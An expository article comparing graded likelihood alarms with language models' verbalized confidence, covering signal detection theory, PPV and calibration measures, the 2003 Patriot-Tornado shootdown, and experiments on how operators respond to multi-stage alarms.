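# Verbalized confidence from language models compared with graded likelihood alarms

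## Alarms, signal detection and calibrated confidence

A likelihood alarm is a warning system with three or more stages, such as green, amber and red, each of which stands for a different probability that a dangerous event is present. Researchers have studied these alarms since the 1980s for places like cockpits and chemical plants, where one operator watches many instruments at once. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can produce something that looks similar when it answers a question and adds that it is 90% sure. Researchers call this verbalized or stated confidence. The likeness is partly superficial, because a properly built amber light is based on a count of how often amber came with a real event. The model generates its 90% as text, which need not be based on any such count. Comparing the two requires some theory of alarms and a few measures that work for both.

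### The Patriot and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft over Kuwait as it descended towards its base, killing both airmen. Patriot is an air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and destroys hostile ones with missiles. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the battery's crew believed they were under attack.

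According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, a symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The crew sent the coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but no answer came, and the board concluded that the transponder had a fault. The summary is short and mentions no likelihood attached to the symbol. The colours on the console do not seem to have supplied one either. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for a university course and so not a strong source, lists green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile, so amber on such a screen names a category rather than a middling chance of attack.

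Yet the classification behind the symbol was quite doubtful. Its criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought them far too broad for the threat from Iraq; an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Ministry of Defence said they had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. Their training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system. US Central Command found that they had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

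Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that this knowledge never reached operator training. During the war, US Patriot units engaged eleven targets, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 82% of the engagements were correct. That percentage would have been a poor guide to the reliability of the symbol seen by the crew that engaged the Tornado, because all nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles and the Tornado was the only target that a US crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile. One case is too few to give that symbol a percentage of its own.

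The evidence does not show that a likelihood on the screen would have saved the aircraft. The board also blamed the transponder, missing identification codes, poor communications and the routing of aircraft, and a crew drilled to trust the machine might have fired at 60% as readily as at 100%. The training changed afterwards. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that such algorithms work in a "black-and-white world" with little capacity for ambiguous cases, and reports that trainees now learn to question the system's classifications.

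### Signal detection

Signal detection theory describes any detector, human or machine, that has to sort cases into two kinds on uncertain evidence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which the detector reduces what it observes to a single number, the strength of the evidence. Real events tend to give higher numbers than non-events, but the numbers for each vary along a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. A number in the overlap could have come from either kind of case.

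The detector therefore needs a threshold, and the alarm sounds when the evidence exceeds it. An alarm is a hit if there is a real event and a false alarm if there isn't. If the alarm doesn't sound, the outcome is a miss when there is a real event and a correct rejection when there isn't. The hit rate is the share of real events that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events that do.

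How well the detector can do depends on how far apart the curves lie. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"). One can work it out from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. When d′ is 0 the curves coincide and the alarm is worthless. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, built two alarms for a simulated quality-control task, one with a d′ of 2.6 and one with 1.05. The better one caught 90% of the faulty products and raised a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones; for the weaker one the figures were 70% and 30%. Moving the threshold changes both rates and leaves d′ where it was.

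An operator who hears an alarm wants to know something else, namely how probable it is that this alarm is true. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, and it depends on the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs among all cases:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) / [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The table works this out for one detector, with a d′ of about 2.6, at three thresholds.

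| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV if half of cases are events | PPV if 1 in 100 is an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 31% | 76% | 3% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| High | 59% | 1% | 98% | 38% |

All six PPV figures are for the same detector. When events are rare, most alarms are false even at the high threshold, which misses four events in ten. The missiles Patriot had to detect were rarer still. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missile engagements in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to 1 enemy. At that ratio, a classifier that never missed a missile and mistook only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile would still produce four false classifications for every true one.

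A low PPV does not show that somebody has set the threshold badly. The best threshold depends on what the mistakes cost as well as on the base rate. Douer and Meyer give the rule, which in words is this: sound the alarm when the evidence is more likely under "event" than under "non-event" by a factor of at least

(odds against an event) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose that one case in a hundred is an event and that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The odds against an event are 99 to 1, so the two terms cancel and the factor is 1, the middle threshold in the table. At that threshold, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, but the operator should still answer all of them.

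### Binary alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Operators often do not respond to every alarm. The usual alarm is binary, either silent or sounding. Its designers typically set the threshold low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that well over half of the conflict alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false. Operators learn from experience how often their alarms are false. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) suggest in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that operators gain a fair picture of the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, which they experience every day. They do not gain a picture of the underlying hit and false alarm rates, the paper suggests.

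After many false alarms, operators respond slowly or stop responding, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people mostly responded at once when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, was 0.39 or higher, but responded slowly when it fell to 0.25. The effect probably doesn't begin at a fixed PPV. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk used a binary alarm with a PPV of 0.43, slightly above the 0.39 that still got quick responses in 1995, and their participants responded to only 38 of 68 alarms. About 29 of the 68 were true. Since all the alarms looked alike, a person who skipped 30 of them at random would have missed about 13 real faults.

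A detector has a number for the strength of its evidence, but a binary alarm discards most of that information by showing the same red light whether the evidence is just over the threshold or overwhelming. A likelihood alarm adds a second threshold to separate weaker alerts from stronger ones, for example by showing a yellow light for the weaker ones. This leaves the detector's d′ unchanged but gives the operator more of the information the detector already had, provided that somebody has measured how often each stage is right.

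### Calibration and discrimination

If we have measured how often an alarm stage is correct, that stage amounts to a stated probability. Stated probabilities can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match what happens. If they are well calibrated, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of their exact values.

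Three hypothetical forecasters answer the same hundred questions and get the same seventy right. The first, Flat, gives every answer 70%. She is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Sorted gives 90% to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 25 are right. He is also perfectly calibrated, and a reader with time to check only half of the answers can check the ones he rated 50%. Boastful divides the answers exactly as Sorted does but gives them 99% and 80%. She is overconfident, but her ratings separate the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones as well as his do.

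Three measures pick up these differences, and most of the research on language models reports at least one of them.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. Zero means perfect calibration. Boastful's answers fall into two groups of equal size, with gaps of 9 and 30 percentage points, so its error is 0.195. The result depends somewhat on how one groups the answers.

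The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score could result from a problem with either or both.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves across its range. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

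| Forecaster | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% always | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Sorted | 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 |
| Boastful | 99% or 80% | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.74 |

Boastful has the worst Brier score of the three, but her confidence is far more useful than Flat's to anyone who knows her habits. That person can read her 99% as 90% and her 80% as 50%, which makes her confidence match Sorted's. This is called recalibration, and it requires only a set of past answers marked right or wrong. It can't do the same for Flat, because she gives every answer the same number, and relabelling that number can't show which answers are more likely to be right.

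AUROC also links these measures to the alarms. When the two bell curves have the same spread, AUROC can be calculated from d′ alone, which gives about 0.97 and 0.77 for the two alarms that Wiczorek and Meyer built. Applying the comparison to generated text means treating a wrong answer as the critical event and low confidence as the evidence for it, so the base rate is the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

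### Three sources of confidence in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The network first learns to do this by predicting a huge amount of existing text. Its developers then have people compare answers and adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. On tasks such as mathematics and programming, they also reward correct answers.

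Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia. One way to estimate its confidence is to read the token probabilities, which might be 0.8 for "Canberra" and 0.15 for "Sydney". Another is sample agreement, which means asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree in meaning; eight in ten might be Canberra. The third is stated confidence, where the user asks how sure the model is and it writes "95%". The three figures need not match. The first two are measurements of the model or its answers, whereas the model generates "95%" as its next few tokens, the same way it generated "Canberra".

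## How a likelihood alarm is built

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced the likelihood alarm in a 1988 article, *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had already used signal detection theory to analyse an automatic alarm together with the person who monitors it. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, report that Sorkin and Woods also argued for alarms that show how strict a threshold the evidence has passed, so that operators could reconsider where to direct their attention.

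In the 1988 design, an automatic monitor computes how likely a malfunction is, and the display shows the result as one of a few messages. O'Brien and Feldman list four of them in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*: certain nominal ("nominal" means normal), possible nominal, possible malfunction and certain malfunction. Sorkin and his co-authors tried one version in colours and another in synthetic speech, so likelihood alarms have used words tied to a computed likelihood from the beginning.

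### From evidence to a coloured light

To build a likelihood alarm, an engineer first combines the sensor readings into a single number, the evidence value. O'Brien and Feldman, in work for NASA, simulated a machine with four gauges. Each gauge's readings averaged 3 when the machine was healthy and 4 when it was failing, with a standard deviation of 1.54, so one gauge had a d′ of 1/1.54, or 0.65. Averaging four independent gauges halves the standard deviation but leaves the difference between the means unchanged, which doubles d′ to 1.30.

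The evidence value can also come from a trained classifier. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* describes one for hospital wards that uses data from wearable motion sensors to estimate the probability that a patient is getting out of bed.

Accuracy still seems to be a problem for alarms, at least for those that predict future events. Wickens and Colcombe point out that the further ahead a cockpit alert predicts, the less certain it is where each aircraft will go. The simulated conflict alert in their first experiment had a d′ of only 1.33. Clark and Bustamante therefore seem too hopeful about such alarms when they call accuracy a minor issue on the grounds that modern sensors and algorithms work almost perfectly.

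Next the engineer sets thresholds on the evidence value. Each threshold adds a stage, so two make three stages. Only the lowest threshold affects how many cases raise any alert. With the bed-exit classifier, raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.70 reduced false alarms from 4.0 to 0.7 an hour but lowered the share of bed exits caught from 94% to 87%. A designer could keep both thresholds and show amber between 0.20 and 0.70 and red above 0.70.

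To attach a probability to each stage of the scale, somebody has to run the detector on cases with known outcomes and count how many alerts at each stage were true. A classifier that already produces probabilities needs the same check, because a threshold of 0.70 corresponds to a 70% chance only if the probabilities are well calibrated. The bed-exit classifier's mean prediction of 2.0% was close to the observed rate of 2.1%, but it gave very few cases a middling probability. Of about 169 real bed exits in the data, only about 12 would have fallen in the amber band.

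Small counts like this leave wide margins of error. If 14 of 16 red lights turn out to be true, the observed PPV is 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would require about 160 red lights, which could take years to collect if the event is rare.

Finally, each stage needs a colour, a sound or a phrase. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, used all three in a simulated cockpit. Their low-likelihood alarm was a yellow circle with the word "WARNING" and a low tone, and their high-likelihood alarm was a red circle with "DANGER" and a much higher tone. They concede that such cues may also affect how urgent an alarm seems. Urgency differs from likelihood, since a slow leak can be certain but not urgent, and a possible collision ten seconds away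 is urgent even at a 20% likelihood. Colours are difficult to use for likelihood because many alerts use them for urgency, and cockpit guidance from the US regulator, the FAA (2013), calls for a suitable format for each urgency level.

Phrases are no more exact. In the chemical plant simulated by Wiczorek and colleagues, the four-stage alarm labelled a container's molecular weight "potentially too high" at yellow, "probably too high" at amber and "too high" at red. The amber alerts were right only half the time, which is low for "probably". The binary alarm also used "too high", and it was wrong for 39 of its 68 alerts. The researchers therefore taught participants what the alerts meant by having them practise on 100 containers, with a sound after each wrong decision, and then telling them the true PPVs.

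### One detector, three displays

The settings in that experiment show what extra stages add. Out of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and the detector had a d′ of 1.7. All three displays had the same lowest threshold, a little below the average evidence value for sound containers, so each of them raised 68 alerts. The published PPVs give these whole-number counts:

| Display | Light | Containers | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
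|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 29 | 39 | 43% |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 37 | 29% |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Four-stage | Amber | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 28 | 18% |
| All three | Green | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3% |

The yellow lights are alerts, yet they lower the chance that a container is faulty. Before the detector checks a container, that chance is 30%. A yellow light on the three-stage display lowers it to 29%, so the operator learns almost nothing. On the four-stage display, a yellow light lowers it to 18%, which is mild evidence that the container is sound.

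A stage's PPV is also an average over containers with quite different chances of being faulty. If the evidence follows normal distributions, a container that only just sets off the three-stage yellow light has about a 7% chance of being faulty, and one that only just misses red has about a 70% chance. The four-stage display splits this range at about 36%.

### When to act on a light

Whether the split helps depends on what the operator's mistakes cost. Suppose that a needless action costs F and a miss costs M. If the operator acts on every light of one colour, the share that is false, 1 − PPV, costs F each time. If the operator ignores them all, the share that is true, PPV, costs M each time. Acting is cheaper when PPV × M is greater than (1 − PPV) × F, which rearranges to:

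act when PPV > F / (F + M)

If both mistakes cost the same, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss costs twice as much, it is 33%.

The next table applies this rule to the three displays. The calculation assumes an ideal operator who knows every PPV and has no other information, and it measures losses on the 68 alerts in units of one needless repair. It is not in the paper by Wiczorek and colleagues, whose participants lost two points for either kind of mistake.

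| Cost of a miss | Cut-off | Binary | Three-stage | Four-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a needless repair | 50% | 29 | 17 | 17 |
| Twice as much | 33% | 39 | 32 | 23 |
| Three times as much | 25% | 39 | 39 | 29 |
| Five times as much | 17% | 39 | 39 | 39 |

With equal costs, the share of the binary alarm's alerts that are correct, 43%, is below the cut-off, so the ideal operator ignores all 68 alerts and misses 29 faults. With the three-stage alarm, the operator repairs the 16 red containers, two of them needlessly, and misses the 15 faults under yellow, which makes 17 errors. The fourth stage doesn't improve on this, because amber alerts are correct exactly half the time, so acting on them leads to as many errors as ignoring them. Little further improvement was possible, because even an operator who could read the evidence value itself would make about 17 errors in the 100 containers,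 compared with 18 for either likelihood alarm once the fault under green is included.

When a miss counts twice as much as a needless repair, amber is worth acting on but yellow isn't. The operator now repairs 11 sound containers and misses six faults, for a loss of 23 (11 + 2 × 6). With the three-stage alarm the loss is 32, because the nine faults that would have been amber are shown as yellow and go unrepaired. Splitting a stage therefore helps only if the operator's cut-off falls between the PPVs of the two new stages, because otherwise the operator treats both the same way. Once a miss counts more than about 4.7 times as much as a needless repair, the ideal operator answers every alert and the colours make no difference.

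Instead of adding a stage, a designer could move the binary alarm's threshold. With its only threshold at the amber line, a binary alarm would light up for 34 containers, 23 of them faulty, and an operator for whom a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm would lose the same 23 units as with four stages. Wiczorek and colleagues raise this possibility, and *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) later included a binary alarm with a higher threshold in its comparison. In theory, the advantage of a likelihood alarm is that its designer doesn't need to know in advance how operators weigh misses against false alarms. Two operators with different cut-offs can use the same display, and so can one operator whose weighting changes during a shift.

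The costs in the rule must include whatever the right choice would have gained. In the simulation by Bustamante and Bliss, ignoring a true alarm lost three points, while checking it earned one point and resetting the engine then earned two more. Checking a false alarm lost one point, which cancelling the alarm won back, while ignoring it earned one point. For someone who always reads the engine data correctly, ignoring a true alarm is therefore six points worse than checking it, and checking a false alarm is one point worse than ignoring it. The ratio of costs is six to one, rather than the three to one given by the initial penalties alone, so the cut-off is 1/7, or 14%.

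That is just below the 18% of alarms that were true on their binary display. An ideal user would check all 100 alarms in a session and score 54 points. The likelihood version divided the same alarms into 16 red, 14 of them true, and 84 yellow, four of them true. Checking only the red alarms would score 110 points but leave four engine faults undetected. An airline that found this unacceptable would need to set a higher penalty for a miss.

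Operators can often look for themselves as well. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the rule for combining an alert with one's own observation. It is the rule for setting an alarm's threshold, with the light's PPV in place of the base rate: act if your own evidence favours a real event by a factor of at least

((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (F / M)

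If an operator has no evidence of their own, the two likelihoods are equal and the formula reduces to the simple cut-off. With equal costs, an operator at the four-stage display should repair a yellow container only if their own evidence favours a fault by at least about 4.7 to 1. After a red light, they should repair it unless their own evidence favours a sound container by more than 7 to 1. Meyer and Kuchar state that this assumes the operator and the alarm have uncorrelated information about the case. If both rely on the same faulty scale, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

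### What happens when faults become rare

Clark and Bustamante note that designers can change an alarm's accuracy and threshold but not the base rate. In their experiment, they set the reliability of a simulated engine alarm to 10% or 90% by changing how often the engines failed.

The effect is easiest to calculate by putting the PPV formula into odds. At any stage,

odds that a case is a real event = (share of events that reach the stage / share of non-events that reach it) × odds of an event

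The fraction in brackets belongs to the detector and its thresholds. For the red stage in the chemical plant it is 14/30 divided by 2/70, or about 16. If the plant improves and only 3 containers in 100 are faulty, the odds of a fault fall from 30:70 to 3:97, and every light changes its meaning:

| Light | Share faulty, 30 faults in 100 | Share faulty, 3 faults in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary red | 43% | 5% |
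| Red on either likelihood alarm | 88% | 34% |
| Amber | 50% | 7% |
| Four-stage yellow | 18% | 2% |
| Green | 3% | 0.2% |

The detector is unchanged, but two out of three red lights are now false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an ideal operator would stop responding even to red. An operator who had learned the colours in the old plant would keep repairing red containers, and most of those repairs would be unnecessary.

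A designer who knows the new base rate can recalculate the PPVs and tell the operators. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy for this detector, because bringing the red stage's PPV back to 88% would take a threshold so high that only about one fault in fifty reached it. A more accurate detector performs far better when faults are rare. In the simulation by Bustamante and Bliss, engine faults had a base rate of 1 in 100, but the alarm had a d′ of 3.98, and its red stage caught 14 of 18 faults with a PPV of 88%.

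### What the design depends on

A likelihood alarm needs a single, precisely defined event as well as a stable base rate. Wickens and Colcombe counted an aircraft as a conflict if it would pass within three miles. Their middle stage, an amber border or a synthetic voice repeating "traffic", covered aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, and about half of these were conflicts. If the limit had been four miles, all those alerts would have been true.

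The detector has to stay the same after it is measured. Suppose the scale in the chemical plant drifts and all evidence values rise by half a standard deviation. The detector's d′ is unchanged, but more sound containers now cross the red threshold, and red's PPV falls from 88% to below 80%. A software update that changes the scores has the same kind of effect, and nobody would notice it from the colours.

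Someone must also be able to find out afterwards whether each alert was true, which is difficult because people act on alarms. If a pilot turns away after a conflict alert, the aircraft pass at a safe distance, and a simple log would record a false alarm. If operators inspect only the red containers, nobody learns how many of the yellow ones were faulty. The count has to come from cases that people checked regardless of the light, or from a trial where the outcome was known from the start.

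An operator who sees no alert is also relying on a probability. In the chemical plant, there was still a 3% chance of a fault when the light was green. In the first experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, the three-level alert stayed silent for 25 aircraft, and seven of them (28%) were conflicts.

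## How operators respond to graded alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested their 1988 design on people who also had to do a tracking task, keeping a drifting cursor on its target. Some of the alarms had two states and others had four. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the four-state alarm had no effect on tracking, but people handled the alarms better with it when tracking was difficult. Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that the experiment had only four participants.

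Bustamante and Bliss mention a worry, raised in the same article, that likelihood information could make pilots respond less often and so make flying less safe. Later experiments show that people do respond less often, but whether this is dangerous depends on which alerts they skip.

### Which alerts people answer

In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey published an experiment with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant described above, where 68 of every 100 containers set off an alert and 29 of those 68 were faulty. A new container arrived every eight seconds, and participants could repair it or let it pass. In the meantime, they ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing in the result. A correct order earned 1.5 points, and a wrong decision about a container lost two points. Half of the participants had a binary alarm and half had a three-stage alarm. Half of each group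 could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

Among participants who had no picture, the binary group repaired about 70% of the containers that set off the alarm. The likelihood group repaired 99% of the red containers but only 31% of the amber ones, or 47% overall. The likelihood group ignored more alerts than the binary group, as the concern raised in 1988 would suggest, but most of the alerts it ignored were false.

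Zirk and colleagues describe two habits that explain much of how people respond to alarms. In extreme responding, people answer at least 90% of the alarms or at most 10% of them. In probability matching, they answer some of the alarms, and more of them the more often the alarms are true. Answering 70% of a set of identical alarms is odd, because nothing distinguishes that 70% from the rest. Which habit people follow depends on the alarms' positive predictive value (PPV). In one earlier experiment, the share of people who answered nearly every alarm rose from 8% at a PPV of 0.5 to 90% at a PPV of 0.9.

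Probability matching leads to extra errors, even though it sounds sensible. If 29 of 68 identical alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a person who ignores them all makes 29 errors, while one who answers 43% of them, to match the PPV, makes about 33. A likelihood alarm reduces these extra errors because it gives some alerts a PPV so high that almost everyone answers them.

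Wiczorek and colleagues then compared the three displays whose settings appear in the tables above. They divided 44 students into three groups, one for each display, and none of the students could check a container. The binary group responded to 38 of 68 alarms. The three-stage group responded to all 16 red lights and 12 of the 52 yellow ones. The four-stage group responded to all 16 red lights, 12 of the 18 amber ones and one of the 34 yellow ones.

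The students could base their decisions only on the colour, so their responses imply about 35 wrong decisions on the 68 alerts with the binary alarm, 22 with three stages and 18 with four. An ideal operator would make 29, 17 and 17. The group with four stages therefore came within about one error of ideal use, although this was easy because either response to amber was equally good. The measured errors also decreased from two stages to three to four, and all the differences between the groups were statistically significant.

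Adding still more stages probably would not help. Zirk and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Shurtleff in which people sorted polygons into friends and foes with the help of a binary alarm or one with four, six or eight stages. The four-stage and eight-stage alarms led to better performance than the binary one, but performance did not differ among the three graded alarms.

### Whether people miss fewer real events

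A false alarm in the chemical plant leads to a needless repair, but in many real settings misses kill people. The evidence on misses is less favourable to likelihood alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues found that both likelihood alarms reduced needless repairs, but found no significant difference in misses. Wiczorek and Manzey credit their three-stage alarm with fewer misses as well as fewer false alarms, but they tested only the total number of errors, and their response rates do not show fewer misses. The binary group left about 30% of 29 true alarms unanswered, which is about nine. The likelihood group left 69% of the 15 true amber alerts unanswered, which is about ten.

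Bustamante and Bliss got a much better result. Their 30 students flew two half-hour sessions in a simulated cockpit, one with each type of alarm. They answered an alarm by pressing a key to look up the engine readings. With the binary alarm, they answered 56% of the true alarms and 54% of the false ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. With the likelihood alarm, they answered 80% of the true alarms and 27% of the false ones. The increase in true alarms answered was larger when the workload was high.

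The next table compares the three experiments. The cockpit percentages come from the published results. The chemical plant percentages are calculated from the response to each colour, assuming that people could not tell true from false alerts of the same colour.

| Task | Display | True alerts shown as red | True alerts answered | False alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, 30 people without the picture | Binary | all | 70% | 70% |
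| | Three-stage | 48% | 64% | 34% |
| Plant, 44 people | Binary | all | 56% | 56% |
| | Three-stage | 48% | 60% | 27% |
| | Four-stage | 48% | 70% | 23% |
| Cockpit, 30 people | Binary | all (in yellow) | 56% | 54% |
| | Two levels of alert | 78% | 80% | 27% |

With graded alarms, people answered far fewer false alerts in every comparison. The share of true alerts they answered rose sharply in the cockpit, fell slightly in one plant experiment and rose modestly in the other. An experiment with about 15 people in each group could easily fail to detect a modest rise, so a finding of "no significant difference in misses" does not rule out a difference.

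The third column probably explains most of the contrast. If people answer every red light, then

share of true alerts answered = R + (1 − R) × L

where R is the share of true alerts that reach red and L is the share of lower alerts that people answer. Suppose that they answer a quarter of the lower alerts. In the plant, where R is 0.48, they answer 61% of the true alerts. In the cockpit, where R is 0.78, they answer 83%. The cockpit alarm had a much higher d′ than the plant's, so it could place most real faults in red without also placing many false ones there. A likelihood alarm is therefore most likely to reduce misses when the detector is already good. With a mediocre detector, half of the real events end up in the stage that people have learned to ignore.

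### The case for a stricter binary alarm

With the four-stage alarm, people responded to red alerts and most amber ones, but treated yellow as if it were green. They may have reduced the four stages to two, with the dividing line between yellow and amber. If so, a binary alarm with its threshold at that line should work just as well and be simpler.

Zirk and colleagues tested this with 59 people in the same plant, split into four groups. One group had the four-stage alarm, one the three-stage alarm, and one the usual binary alarm with its low threshold. The fourth group had a binary alarm with its threshold at the amber line, and 69% of its alarms were true.

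The joint d′ of the person and the alarm was highest with the strict binary alarm, and the number of misses was lowest, even though the alarm itself was silent for more faults than the others were. The four-stage alarm led to a higher joint d′ than the usual binary alarm but not to significantly fewer misses. The three-stage alarm had no significant advantage over the usual binary alarm on any measure. Of the 14 people who used the four-stage alarm, ten ignored nearly all the yellow lights and half responded to nearly all the amber ones, so many of them had reduced the display to two states.

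The users of the strict alarm all had the same number of misses and the same number of false alarms, which suggests that they obeyed it every time. Given the detector's settings, each of them would have missed seven of 30 faults and repaired 11 sound containers. Their joint d′ would then be 1.7, the same as the detector's.

This is a serious objection to likelihood alarms, and it has some support elsewhere. Wiczorek and Manzey cite a 2009 study in which a likelihood alarm with a low first threshold did no better than a binary alarm prone to misses. But the container experiment was close to the best case for a strict alarm. Participants had no information of their own about the containers, so the best they could do was obey the detector. Misses and false alarms were penalized equally, and the threshold suited those penalties. An operator with information the detector lacked, or for whom a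 miss was five times as bad as a false alarm, would have had reason to want the yellow lights.

The base rate matters even more. Faults occurred in 30 out of 100 containers, a rate that Zirk and colleagues admit is much higher than in most real settings. If only 3 out of 100 containers were faulty, just 13% of the strict alarm's signals would be true, and the cry-wolf effect would probably return. Raising the threshold far enough to prevent this would leave most faults undetected.

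Zirk and colleagues also argue that few developers will choose a high threshold, because a developer could be held responsible for an accident that the alarm had the evidence to detect but did not signal. They suggest hospitals as a possible exception, because a patient's condition often worsens gradually and a strict alarm may merely sound later. For most other places they recommend four stages as a compromise. That seems reasonable, though the reason is as much legal as psychological.

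### Attention left for other work

Operators usually have other tasks, and one hope for likelihood alarms was that they would save time. Wiczorek and Manzey found some evidence that they do. Participants with the three-stage alarm completed more chemical orders than those with the binary alarm, whether or not they could open the picture of the container.

Among participants who could open the picture, the likelihood alarm saved time by reducing the number of checks. People with the binary alarm checked 92% of the alerts and repaired almost nothing without checking. People with the likelihood alarm also checked 92% of the amber alerts, but they repaired 63% of the red containers straight away. That works out at about 63 checks per 100 containers for the binary group and 54 for the likelihood group. Because the picture showed conclusively whether a container needed repair, both groups made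 few errors, and the likelihood alarm no longer had any advantage in accuracy.

Trust was higher overall in the group with the likelihood alarm than in the group with the binary alarm. But when people could check the alerts, trust in the binary alarm rose slightly over the session, while trust in the likelihood alarm fell. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that trust in the likelihood alarm fell because people checked mainly its amber alerts, most of which were false, so the alerts they checked were less accurate than its alerts overall. An operator who checks only the doubtful alerts will underestimate the system unless someone keeps count of how often all its alerts are correct.

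The saving in time did not reappear in either later experiment in the same plant, where the likelihood alarms made no difference to the number of orders. Wiczorek and colleagues attribute this to their binary group, which answered only 55% of its alarms and so had less time to save. Checking was also quick and easy in the 2014 experiment. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking more demanding and found no benefit over a binary alarm. This is disappointing, because an alarm that helps people decide what to check should be most useful when checks are demanding.

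Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit from graded alerts for pilots. Two groups of 12 student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying, while an alert helped them spot aircraft on a collision course. Each pilot used both a two-level and a three-level alert. In the first experiment, the two-level alert produced ten false alerts and ten misses for every 80 aircraft. In the second, its threshold was lower, and it produced 16 false alerts and four misses.

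The third level did not make the pilots faster or more accurate overall in either experiment. In the first, their tracking error was about 7% higher with it. In the second, it lowered their accuracy at spotting conflicts when the tracking was difficult, the opposite of the 1988 result. Pilots also tended to respond more slowly after the threshold was lowered, but only with the three-level alert.

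Lowering the threshold did little other harm. The pilots in the second experiment tracked better than those in the first and spotted conflicts far more accurately (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89). Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain this. In a dissertation with four experiments on the same kind of display, Colcombe reports that more false alarms worsened performance on both tracking and a memory task. Adding a third alert level did not reduce that harm. The two works disagree about how harmful frequent false alerts are, but graded alerts did not solve the problem in either.

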